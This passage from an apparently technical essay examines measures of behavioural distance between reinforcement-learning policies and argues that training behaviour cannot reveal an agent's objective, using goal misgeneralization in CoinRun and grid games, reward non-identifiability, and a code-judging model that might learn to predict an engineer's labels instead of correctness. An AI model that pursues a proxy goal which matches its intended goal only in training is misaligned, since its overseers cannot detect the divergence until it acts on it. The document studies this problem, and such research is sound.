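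To set the threshold δ, Fu and colleagues first trained two policies with no requirement to differ and measured the distance between them. They then tried thresholds from 1 to 2 times that distance and found that 1.2 or 1.4 times worked in every task. A threshold of 0.004 therefore means 20% or 40% further apart than two ordinary policies for that task. Scaling the threshold this way is sensible, but the baseline distance comes from a single pair of policies, and another pair might have given a different distance.

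Sun and colleagues use more runs. Their default threshold is the average distance between policies that differ only in their seeds. Many pairs of ordinary runs must be further apart than this average, so exceeding it once is weak evidence that a policy is unusual. Their actual requirement is stricter, because a new policy must exceed the threshold against every earlier one. They trained ten ordinary policies and then ten new ones, so the last had to be further than the threshold from 19 others. On a simulated hopper, most ordinary agents jumped as far as they could and fell over. One of the new methods ends a training attempt when the agent gets too close to an earlier policy, then starts another. It raised the average reward from 1,292 to 2,536. Still higher thresholds eventually lowered the reward, because fewer good policies satisfied them.

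Sometimes the threshold can be based on the task. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, an agent moves on a plane with four or five landmarks and earns a reward for touching any of them. The distance between two policies is the distance between their final positions. The researchers placed the landmarks far enough apart that the distance between runs ending at different landmarks always exceeds the threshold. Policies trained one after another found on average 3.5 of four landmarks and 4.5 of five, while policies trained together found 2.0 and 2.2. In most tasks, nobody knows the possible solutions beforehand, so the threshold can't be set this way.

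### Closeness does not sort policies into groups

Suppose two policies count as the same when the distance between them is less than 1, and three policies lie at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on a line. The policy at 0.6 counts as the same as each of the others, but those two count as different from each other. Being closer than the threshold is therefore not a transitive relation, even though the distance is a metric.

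This makes the number of distinct policies depend on the order in which one considers them. A greedy filter goes through the policies one at a time and keeps each one that is at least δ from all those already kept. If it starts at 0, it rejects 0.6 and keeps 1.2, for a total of two. If it starts at 0.6, it rejects both others and keeps only one.

Clustering removes the dependence on order but requires choosing a linkage rule. Single linkage joins two groups if any member of one is close to any member of the other. It puts all three policies in one group, and it would do the same with a chain of 100 policies spaced 0.6 apart, whose ends are 59.4 apart. Complete linkage joins two groups only if all their members are close to each other. It produces two groups here, but the policy at 0.6 could go into either.

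The greedy count has an upper and a lower bound. At threshold δ, the filter keeps at most as many policies as the largest set whose members are all at least δ apart. It keeps at least as many as the largest set whose members are all at least 2δ apart, because no kept policy can be closer than δ to two members of that set. In the example, the upper bound is two and the lower bound is one. A paper that counts distinct policies could report both bounds instead of a single number that depends on order.

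Fu and colleagues avoid the problem when they grade their football policies, because they count two policies as the same only if their passing routes are identical, and identity is transitive. But a route with one extra pass then counts as a new strategy, just as a completely different attack does. Their count also shows that keeping policies a set distance apart does not guarantee different strategies. When they trained ten policies with the Wasserstein version of SIPO for three attackers against one defender, the ten used an average of only 5.7 distinct routes. Some of the ten may have been closer together than the threshold allows, since SIPO enforces it with penalties.

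### Testing against sampling error

A distance calculated from recorded runs is almost never zero, even between two batches from the same policy, so we need to know how large this sampling error is.

Kanervisto and colleagues tested how stable their distances were with 10 to 100 trajectories per policy, after rescaling each repetition's distances to run from 0 to 1. Their results therefore show only whether the relative distances between policies are stable, which is enough for drawing a map. A fixed threshold also requires stable absolute distances. If every distance doubled in one repetition, the rescaled distances would stay the same, but many pairs could cross the threshold.

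A permutation test estimates the error from the recorded runs themselves. As *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (2024) explains, two samples from the same distribution are interchangeable, so shuffling them together should make little difference. For two policies the steps are:

1. Compute the distance between the batch of runs from one policy and the batch from the other.
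2. Pool all the runs, deal them at random into two batches of the original sizes, and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat the second step many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original one.

A small p-value, conventionally below 0.05, is evidence that the policies differ. The shuffled batches contain the same sampling error as the original ones, so the test accounts for it. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) defines the test for any statistic that ignores the order of the runs within each batch, which includes nearly any behavioural distance. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) uses the same shuffling with a kernel-based statistic. If the distance relies on a trained scoring network, one must retrain the network after each shuffle or train it on separate runs. Otherwise the network has already learned to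 separate the original batches, and they will look further apart than any shuffled ones.

The result of a permutation test depends on what we shuffle. The night guard tosses a coin each evening to choose a door and stands there all night. We record his position 1,000 times a night for six nights and split the nights into two batches of three. The first batch has two nights at the front door and one at the back, and the second has one at the front and two at the back. If we shuffle the 6,000 positions individually, the p-value is practically zero, and we wrongly conclude that the batches came from different guards. If we shuffle whole nights, the p-value is 1, because every way of dividing these six nights leaves the batches at least this unequal. Positions from the same night aren't independent evidence, and neither are states from the same trajectory.

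A claim about a whole set of policies requires a stricter significance level for each pair, because more comparisons produce more false differences. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so if all ten behave identically, testing each pair at the 0.05 level will still produce about two false differences on average.

### A significant difference can be trivial

Suppose two agents try to stand still, one at 0 and the other 1 millimetre away, and each agent's position varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. With 100 runs of each agent, the gap is about 0.7 times its standard error (the typical sampling error in the measured gap), so a test will usually fail to detect the gap. With 10,000 runs of each, the agents' behaviour is unchanged, but the gap is about 7 times its standard error and practically any test will detect it.

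A p-value measures the evidence that two policies differ at all. Two neural networks trained separately almost always differ somewhere, so a test with enough runs will find a significant difference between nearly every pair. A large p-value doesn't show that two policies are the same, because a test with few runs can miss a difference that matters.

It is more useful to estimate the distance with a margin of error and check whether the whole range lies above or below a threshold. With 10,000 runs, the estimated distance between the agents would be 1 millimetre, give or take about 0.3, and someone who had decided that differences under a centimetre are irrelevant could call the agents equivalent. This still requires choosing a threshold, which a significance test avoids only by setting the threshold to zero.

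### Repeated training as the baseline

Even training runs that differ only in their seed produce different policies. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents trained this way to reach goals on an 8×8 grid had success rates from about 0.26 to 0.67 in the final evaluation. Training statistics did little to predict these differences. Two seeds with success rates of 0.39 and 0.40 during training later scored 0.67 and 0.43.

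Part of such a spread can come from the evaluation rather than the policies. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) separates these two sources for four methods of teaching a low-cost robot arm by demonstration. The researchers compared models trained from different seeds and tested some models twice on the same ten placements. They detected no difference between seeds for π0.5, a pretrained model. For SmolVLA, also pretrained, seeds differed in whether the arm started moving at all. Diffusion Policy, trained from scratch, was the least repeatable between seeds and between tests of the same model.

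A method for finding varied policies should therefore beat repeated ordinary training. In Fu and colleagues' three football scenarios, sets of four ordinary training runs produced on average 2.7, 1.7 and 2.0 distinct strategies, while the Wasserstein version of SIPO produced 3.0 in each. For the corner kick, the MMD method of Masood and Doshi-Velez found 1.7 strategies and the cross-entropy method of Zhou and colleagues found 1.6, both slightly fewer than four ordinary runs.

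SIPO's advantage is plausible but rests on three sets of policies per scenario. The number of strategies in each set is a whole number, so it can be worked out from the published averages and standard deviations. For the corner kick, the sets contain 2, 3 and 4 strategies with SIPO, and 1, 2 and 3 with ordinary training. Of the 20 ways to divide these six counts into two groups of three, 5 give the first group a total at least as high as SIPO's, so p = 0.25. For the counter-attack, p = 0.15. The kernel version of SIPO does better on the counter-attack, with 3, 3 and 4 strategies against 1, 2 and 2 for ordinary training. Only one of the 20 divisions gives a total that high, so p = 0.05. The Wasserstein version's policies also won less often than ordinarily trained ones, averaging 56% of corner kicks against 71%, and 41% of counter-attacks against 50%.

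The same logic applies to the engineer who changes a reward and sees the robot's gait change, but now the engineer shuffles training runs. The engineer trains several seeds with each reward, then subtracts the average distance between runs with the same reward from the average distance between runs with different rewards. Repeatedly shuffling the runs between the two rewards and recomputing this difference shows how often seeds alone produce a difference this large. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses permutation tests of this kind, with runs as the units, to compare algorithms.

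Three seeds per reward are too few for this test. There are only ten ways to split six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With five seeds per reward, it is 1/126, or 0.008. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) found that 11 of the 18 papers using a common set of simulated robots at one 2022 conference had only three to five runs. The AdaStop test starts with a few runs per method, often five, and adds more only if the result is still unclear, while correcting for the repeated looks at the data. On a simulated hopper, ten runs were enough to separate one algorithm from two others, but 30 could not separate it from a third. AdaStop compares scores, but the same approach would suit a behavioural distance.

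*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how a single training run per reward can mislead. The study trained policies with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithfulness, using three seeds for each, and measured what it calls behavioural dependence. The values were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. All six were statistically significant within their own runs. But the spread between seeds was larger than the difference between the rewards, so training one policy with each could have made either reward appear to give the higher value.

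### Making separate runs agree

Hussing and colleagues treat the variation between seeds as something to reduce. They define the variability of a training method as

V = E[Σ μ(s) δ(π(·|s), π′(·|s))],

where π and π′ come from two independent runs, δ is a divergence between their action probabilities, and μ is the visitation distribution averaged over all the policies the method can produce. A method that ignores its data and always returns the same policy has V = 0, so the number is useful only alongside the return.

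QED limits the differences between runs' policies by adjusting how random the policies are. Many training methods estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action and choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so a higher temperature α makes the policy more random. If two runs' estimates in a state differ by at most Δ, the KL between their policies there is at most 2Δ/α. This is because the log ratio of the two probabilities has one term from the values and one from the normalising constants, each at most Δ/α in size. QED therefore raises the temperature wherever estimates disagree. A run has no access to the other runs' estimates, so QED uses the disagreement between two value networks within the same run. Across tasks, this disagreement early in training correlated well with disagreement between seeds (R² = 0.77).

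Hussing and colleagues added QED to two existing algorithms and tested them on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each. The KL between runs fell by about two orders of magnitude. With MAD-SAC, an algorithm that also trains its value networks on simulated data from a learned model, the spread in returns shrank by up to half, and QED's strongest setting lowered the return by about 5%. With SAC, a simpler algorithm, the spread didn't shrink and the return fell by over 10%, because some runs became unstable and failed to learn.

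However, a higher temperature can lower KL without resolving any disagreement. Suppose one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.9, and another values them at 0.9 and 1.0:

| Temperature | Chance that each run takes its preferred action | KL between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.005 |

The two runs prefer opposite actions in every row. The policies in the 18 tasks are Gaussian, and the KL between them also falls when they become more random. If the standard deviation of the actions grows fivefold and the gap between the average actions halves, KL falls by a factor of 5² × 2², or 100. A reduction of two orders of magnitude could therefore reflect a modest change in the policies' average actions.

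To address this objection, Hussing and colleagues ran the MAD-SAC policies for 100 steps and added up the straight-line distances between the actions of different seeds. These distances also fell substantially, and more so with stronger settings of QED, so greater randomness doesn't appear to explain the whole effect. But the paper doesn't show how much of the drop in KL comes from closer average actions and how much from wider spreads. Recalculating KL with the new averages and the old spreads would separate the two.

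There is less evidence about states, because it comes from one task, the running cheetah, with three runs per method and 25 steps from a fixed start. The three runs with QED all began with a wide jump, while the ordinary runs began in three different ways. The researchers chose this task partly because QED reached a fairly low KL on it. Measuring a state distance on all 18 tasks would show whether the policies also move more alike on the other tasks.

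### Scoring a whole set

A threshold can also apply to a set of policies, by requiring the smallest distance between any two members to be at least δ. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score for the whole set, based on a determinant. The method, Diversity via Determinants, describes each policy by its actions in a sample of states and fills a matrix K with the similarities between policies. Each entry is the Gaussian kernel from MMD, applied to two policies' lists of actions, φᵢ and φⱼ, with bandwidth ℓ. The diversity of the set is the determinant of K. For two policies with similarity k, this is 1 − k². For a set of any size, it is 0 if any two policies are identical, and close to 1 if all of them are far apart compared with ℓ.

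Here are four sets of three policies, each described by a single number, with ℓ = 1:

| Policies | Mean distance | Minimum distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 6.7 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 6.7 | 5 | 1.00 |

The mean distance can't distinguish a set with a duplicate from an evenly spread one. The minimum detects the duplicate, but it depends only on the closest pair, so it gives the second and third sets the same score. The determinant distinguishes all four sets, but only at a suitable scale. With ℓ = 10, the third set, which has the positions from case B, scores 0.002.

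Parker-Holder and colleagues argue against using the mean distance. In their example, a small problem has five best policies, which can be pictured as the four corners and the centre of a square with sides of length 2. Replacing the centre with a second copy of a corner raises the mean distance from 1.93 to 2.05, so a search that maximises the mean would choose the duplicate. The determinant and the minimum distance are both higher for the five different policies, so the example gives no reason to choose the determinant over the minimum.

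They also argue that the determinant is low when the policies are all combinations of a few basic ones, even if they are far apart. That is true if similarity is the product φᵢ · φⱼ, but not in general for the Gaussian similarity they mainly use. For example, the policies at 0, 5 and 10 lie on a single line, but their determinant is still 1.00.

The determinant worked well as a training signal. An agent that had to go around a wall to reach its goal succeeded with all ten seeds, while ordinary training and a method that rewards the mean distance both got stuck. On a simulated humanoid, the best of five policies reached a median reward of 6,091, compared with 5,654 for five policies trained without the diversity term. These results show that the score helps in searching for good policies, but they don't show that it ranks sets of policies as a person would.

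Determinants aren't comparable between sets of different sizes. If every pair of policies has a similarity of 0.5, the determinant is 0.75 for a set of two, 0.5 for a set of three and 0.01 for a set of ten, although the minimum distance is the same in all three. Neither measure distinguishes ten copies of one policy from nine different policies plus a copy of one of them, because both measures are zero in both cases, whereas a count of distinct policies would give one and nine.

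## Why behaviour in training cannot settle the objective

If two agents behave alike throughout training, it is tempting to conclude that they have the same objective. If they behave differently, it is tempting to conclude that they have different ones. Neither conclusion follows, whichever distance one uses. The argument has four steps:

1. Two different objectives can produce the same behaviour in every training situation.
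2. A measure computed only from that behaviour puts the two agents at distance zero.
3. Agents with the same objective can behave very differently.
4. A positive distance in training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in objective.

The claim about measures needs less support than the claims about objectives. If the recorded behaviour of two agents has the same distribution, comparing them is no different from comparing one agent with itself. Any positive value comes from the formula itself, as with cross-entropy, or from sampling error. The only way to find a difference is to compare the agents elsewhere, for example by examining their action probabilities in states that training never reaches.

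### One behaviour, two objectives

In case D, one agent seeks a coin and the other seeks the end wall. The original experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward correctly specified the task. But the coin was always against the wall at the right end, so an agent that just ran to the right received the same reward.

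Counting coins is a poor way to find out which objective such an agent has. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind, and the agent then got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, since a coin can lie on the path of an agent that ignores it. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one recorded level, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

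"Seeks the wall" may not be the right description either. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The agent also had a critic, a network that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. At least three objectives therefore fitted the training levels: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. The policy's behaviour in the test fitted moving right, while the critic's estimates fitted reaching the wall.

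Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions (numerical objectives) if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended utility function and one that calls for very different behaviour outside training. They prove that a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may then return one that pursues the wrong utility function. The result doesn't show how often this happens, and real training methods are more likely to return some optimal agents than others.

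For example, a program might learn to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label in the training data is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" get the same reward. The two objectives differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The four-step argument requires only that two objectives share at least one optimal policy. This is a weaker condition than the definition, because objectives can share one optimal policy without sharing all of them. Suppose an agent on a grid stands four steps to the left of a wall, and a coin lies next to the wall but one row higher. The fastest way to the wall is four steps right. The fastest way to the coin is four steps right and one up, in any of five orders. An agent that goes right four times and then up is optimal for both objectives, so an observer who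 sees only that route can't tell which objective it has.

### Distinguishing situations

To tell two objectives apart, one needs a distinguishing situation, where they require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a game level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a substitute goal, such as reaching the wall, is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level gives the agent no reason to drop the substitute.

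A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out an agent that pursues the substitute. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, it can end with such an agent whenever α ≤ ε.

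Much the same reasoning applies to behavioural distances. If a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker act identically on 99% of levels, the total variation distance between their distributions of runs is at most 0.01, however much they differ on the rest. A difference that small would be easy to mistake for sampling error in a few hundred recorded runs.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three grid games with a mouse:

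- In one, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and the substitute goal is to reach the corner.
- In another, it usually lies on a dish, and the substitute goal is to reach the dish.
- In the last, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Keys are usually scarce, so an agent that just collects keys does well.

With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse pursued the substitute until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10% in the corner and key games and about 1% in the dish game. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that repeated the CoinRun experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. There is evidently no general figure for how many distinguishing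 situations training must contain.

Choosing training levels well can make up for the rarity of distinguishing ones. Regret is the gap between an agent's return on a level and the best possible return there. An agent that pursues the substitute has high regret exactly where the two goals conflict, so a method that keeps returning to high-regret levels will favour distinguishing ones. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried led to the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination worked in all three games at every positive share they tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it calculated the best possible return exactly. With estimated returns, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The approach also depends on the reward being correct on the rare levels and on the training program being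 able to produce them.

The number of recorded runs is therefore a poor guide to how much we can learn from them about objectives. A million more levels with the coin at the wall would make every estimated distance more precise, but would not help us tell whether a policy pursues the coin or the wall. By contrast, Brown and Young gave their agents mazes with two objects, where candidate objectives can conflict in every situation.

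### One objective, many behaviours

Agents with the same objective can behave very differently because several policies can tie for optimal. The 5×5 grid of Fu and colleagues, for example, has 70 eight-step routes from one corner to the opposite corner, all optimal for an agent whose objective is to arrive as early as possible. The two routes along the boundary share only their first and last cells, so the total variation between their visits is 7/9. In the corridor, "always left" and "always right" are as far apart as any two policies can be, and both are optimal. The two walkers of case C also tie if the reward depends only on speed.

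*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence from agents trained in a game with two defenders, one adversary and two landmarks, one of which is the goal. Only the defenders know which landmark is the goal. They earn more when the closer defender is near the goal and less when the adversary is near it. The adversary earns more the closer it gets to the goal.

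The researchers trained the agents five times with different seeds. A program then searched for a short set of if-then rules that reproduces each agent's recorded choices. One rule for a defender, for instance, is to move down if the adversary is close by in that direction. To compare two agents, the researchers gave both sets of rules the same description of a situation and looked at which actions each set recommended. The distance is

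1 − (number of actions both recommend) / (number of actions at least one recommends),

averaged over situations. If one set recommends left and down and the other recommends left and up, they share one action out of three, and the distance is 0.67.

The distance between the defenders and the adversary was very high, as one would expect of agents with opposed tasks, but the two defenders differed nearly as much despite having the same task. The paper plots these distances over training but gives no exact values. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders probably developed complementary roles, such as covering one landmark each.

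These distances call for caution because the rules only approximate the policies. In a second game, where two robots deliver shelves in a warehouse, the rules matched at most about 30% of the robots' choices. They did better for the defenders and the adversary in the first game, but late in training they matched none of the adversary's rare moves up or down. Errors in the rules can make any two agents look more different than they are, so it would help to know the distance between rules learned from two batches of one agent's runs.

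Part of the distance between opponents may come from how the rules name agents. "Agent 0" stands for a member of the other side, which is the adversary for a defender and a defender for the adversary, so the same description can refer to different scenes. The result also doesn't hold for every shared task. In the warehouse, the two robots' rules grew more alike during training for every action except turning right.

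The two defenders may also have different objectives. They trained on the same reward, but if one always guards the left landmark and the other always guards the right one, those separate goals might explain their behaviour better than the shared reward does. The study shows that one training reward can produce very different policies, but the tied routes across the grid are firmer support for the claim about objectives, because there the objective is the same by construction.

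### Adding situations outside training

One remedy is to compare the agents in new situations. If we move the coin away from the wall, the two agents of case D go to different places, so any measure that records their positions gives a positive distance. But the two gaits of case C also differ in new situations, as they did in training.

To compare the two on one scale, suppose each agent has four legs and marches on the spot once it reaches its destination. Each foot is either 20 centimetres forward or 20 centimetres back. The ground distance is the average distance between corresponding feet, and we take the Wasserstein distance between long-run visits.

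| Where the coin lies | Coin-seeker and wall-seeker, both trotting | Two coin-seekers, one trotting and one pacing |
|---|---|---|
| At the wall, as in training | 0 | 0.2 metres |
| 10 centimetres before the wall | 0.1 metres | 0.2 metres |
| 5 metres before the wall | 5 metres | 0.2 metres |

The distance between the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker is the distance between the coin and the wall, so it depends on where the experimenter puts the coin, even though the agents are the same in every row. No threshold separates differences in objective from differences in gait, because any threshold low enough to catch the difference in objective when the coin is 10 centimetres from the wall also catches the difference in gait.

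Finding the reward that best separates two policies doesn't settle the objective either. For the two gaits, that reward favours particular foot positions, which neither agent's objective has to include.

Only one of the two distances in the table changes when the coin moves, which is a clue to the objective. The clue is there only because the coin's position was varied, and testing for a preference for walls of a certain colour would have required varying the colour. Even then, the change could have another cause. An agent whose objective is the coin might pace on open ground and trot near obstacles, so that its gait changes with the coin's position.

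New situations can also reveal a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent on a small grid that has learned to reach a goal in a fixed place. If the goal moves and the agent still heads for the old place, it is competently pursuing something else. If the agent has memorised a single route and moves at random when it starts from a different cell, it has failed to learn the task in general. Both agents behave very differently from one that reaches the goal wherever it is. To tell them apart, the researchers compared how well "this agent is seeking some cell" and "this agent follows some arbitrary policy" explain each run. The probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for the agent that headed for the old place and 0.07 for the one that had memorised a route. They warn that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

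### What a complete policy leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind an agent's policy. Even if we knew the agent's action probabilities in every state exactly, we could not fully determine the reward. Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. If we double every reward or add 1 to each, the best policy stays the same, and few people would say that the objective had changed.

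Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward that leave behaviour as it was. A well-known one is potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the additions cancel, because each state's number enters once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign, equally discounted, at the next step. Only −Φ of the starting state is left. All policies that start there gain or lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

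In the corridor, the robot earns 1 for each step it begins in an end cell. With γ = 0.5, let Φ be 2 in the left cell and 0 in the others:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the middle to the left cell | 0 | 1 |
| Staying in the left cell | 1 | 0 |
| From the left cell to the middle | 1 | −1 |
| Staying in the right cell | 1 | 1 |

Under the original reward, the robot benefits from being in the left cell, whereas under the shaped reward it benefits from arriving there and then gets nothing for staying. "Always left" and "always right" still each have a return of 1 under both rewards. Observing a robot that is optimal for γ = 0.5 in this corridor cannot distinguish the two rewards.

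When an action's result is uncertain, other changes to the reward can leave behaviour the same until the odds change. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room and a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B both make the action worth 1 on average, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the odds change to nine to one in favour of A, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward but 1.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred under one set of transition probabilities can be almost arbitrary wherever those probabilities change. This makes it hard to use the inferred objective to predict what an agent will do in new surroundings.

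How much a policy reveals about the reward also depends on how the agent chooses actions. An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much, so many rewards fit. If the agent makes mistakes, and makes worse ones less often, how often it takes each action also shows how much better some actions are than others. Ties can hide information, since always going right is optimal whether both ends of the corridor give reward or only the right end does. A robot that takes every optimal action some of the time would show when both ends are equally good.

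If we have only recorded runs and not the whole policy, the rewards in states that an optimal agent never visits could be almost anything. The main restriction is that they must not make those states worth visiting. Case D is an example, where the unvisited states are the levels in which the coin lies elsewhere.

### Observing an agent under different conditions

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how to remove much of this ambiguity. They study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus λ for randomness, so every action has some probability and better actions have more. For such an agent with policy π, the possible rewards are

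f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where v(s) is the value of state s to the agent and E averages over the next state s′. Any choice of v gives exactly one reward that fits. The corridor has three cells and two actions, so there are six rewards to find. The policy supplies only three independent numbers, one probability per cell, and the other three stay free.

A second policy adds equations that constrain the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies together usually determine the reward up to a constant. The discount factors or transition probabilities must differ enough that the equations have only one solution, apart from that constant.

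In the corridor, a second discount factor is enough to tell the two rewards in the table apart. With γ = 0.9, "always left" and "always right" both have a return of 9 under the original reward. Under the rewards in the right-hand column, "always left" has a return of 1 and "always right" has a return of 9. An agent with the original reward would therefore be indifferent between the two ends, while an agent with the other reward would go right.

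The theorem is a strong reply to the claim that behaviour can never reveal a reward, but it is hard to apply to trained agents. A neural network trained with a discount factor of 0.99 has no setting that changes the factor to 0.9. A second network trained with the new factor may learn a different objective, whereas the theorem assumes that the objective stays the same. Changing the transition probabilities is easier, since one can run the same network in altered levels. But the theorem requires the agent to behave optimally under the altered conditions, and a network that was not trained in them may not. If the two conditions are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

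### Goals and planners

Cao and colleagues assume that they know how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. To infer the reward from a policy, they must therefore split the policy into a planner and a reward. Any reward fits any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

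For the agent that runs past the coin, all of these explanations fit:

- It wants to move right and plans well.
- It wants the coin and plans badly.
- It wants nothing, and its planner always produces this behaviour.
- It wants above all to avoid moving right, and always chooses the worst action for its own goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the odd explanations can't be rejected as too complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. The explanation in which the agent wants nothing and just follows the policy adds almost nothing to that description, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The explanation in which the agent wants the opposite and always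 chooses the worst action is hardly longer than the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the same odd explanations can account for its behaviour across all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one has to add assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. They acknowledge that an explanation's length depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But choosing a language for that reason would itself be an assumption about what is sensible.

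The usual assumption is that the agent is close to optimal. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that any such model of a person will be partly wrong, because the relation between what people want and what they do is too complex for a simple formula. The assumption is often easier to defend for a trained game-playing agent. The CoinRun agent, for example, dodges enemies and reliably reaches the end of the level. If its objective were the coin, its planning would have to fail for coins and succeed for nearly everything else, which is logically possible but which we have no good reason to believe.

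Once we assume competent planning, simplicity becomes more useful. It rules out "seek the coin in levels seen during training and the wall in all others", which fits the observations but is needlessly complicated. It helps much less in choosing between "reach the coin" and "move right" before anyone has moved the coin. A person might find the coin the more natural goal, but Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier for the network to learn. The network's own tendencies determine what it learns, and they may not match an observer's sense of what is simple.

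### Objectives as dispositions

Someone might object that this discussion treats an objective as something hidden behind behaviour. On a dispositional view, an agent's objective is just what it would do in all the situations it could face. Langosco and colleagues' notion of a behavioural objective is close to this view.

The view has clear advantages. It explains why the agents in case D have different objectives even though they make the same moves, since they would act differently if the coin were elsewhere. It also removes some puzzles about rewards, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour under all possible conditions are two descriptions of one objective, just as measurements in metres and feet can describe the same length. And it makes objectives measurable in principle, which is useful for comparing policies.

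The view that an objective is a set of dispositions still doesn't let us infer the objective from training behaviour. What an agent did in training is only a small sample of what it would do, and the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker differ outside that sample. Nor does the view make every behavioural difference a difference in objective. A trotting agent and a pacing agent also have different dispositions, so someone who holds this view still needs a rule for which dispositions belong to the objective and which to style.

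We also need a rule for deciding which dispositions are mistakes. If a coin-seeking agent keeps falling into a pit on the way to the coin, falling into the pit is one of its dispositions, but it would be odd to say that the agent wants to fall. The falls look like mistakes if the agent takes a bridge as soon as one is available, or learns to jump the pit with practice. But calling them mistakes assumes that an agent's better performances show what it wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid assumptions of this kind about an agent's planner.

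The phrase "all the situations it could face" also needs a limit. A neural network that plays CoinRun produces an action for any image, including random noise, and its actions on noise are probably not evidence of its objective. The two agents in case D have the same objective if we count only levels with the coin at the wall, but different objectives if we also count levels with the coin elsewhere. So on the dispositional view, whether two agents share an objective depends on which situations we count, much as the distance between their policies depends on which reference states we choose.

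## Measures designed to compare objectives

Some measures are designed to compare two agents' goals, regardless of how the agents pursue them. Training behaviour alone can't determine those goals, so each measure adds assumptions. It may require a list of candidate goals, agents competent enough to pursue their goals in new situations, or a model of how goals lead to actions.

### Choices between conflicting goals

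The most direct test puts an agent where two candidate goals conflict and records which one it reaches. Brown and Young did this with 108 agents. They trained 12 agents on one coloured shape each, then made 96 more by training copies of each agent further on one of eight objects. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair in random mazes. Half of the 24 objects had a colour or shape that none of the agents had trained on. An agent's preference table lists, for each pair, how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

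Brown and Young then summarised each table by giving every object a score V, using the formula behind chess ratings:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

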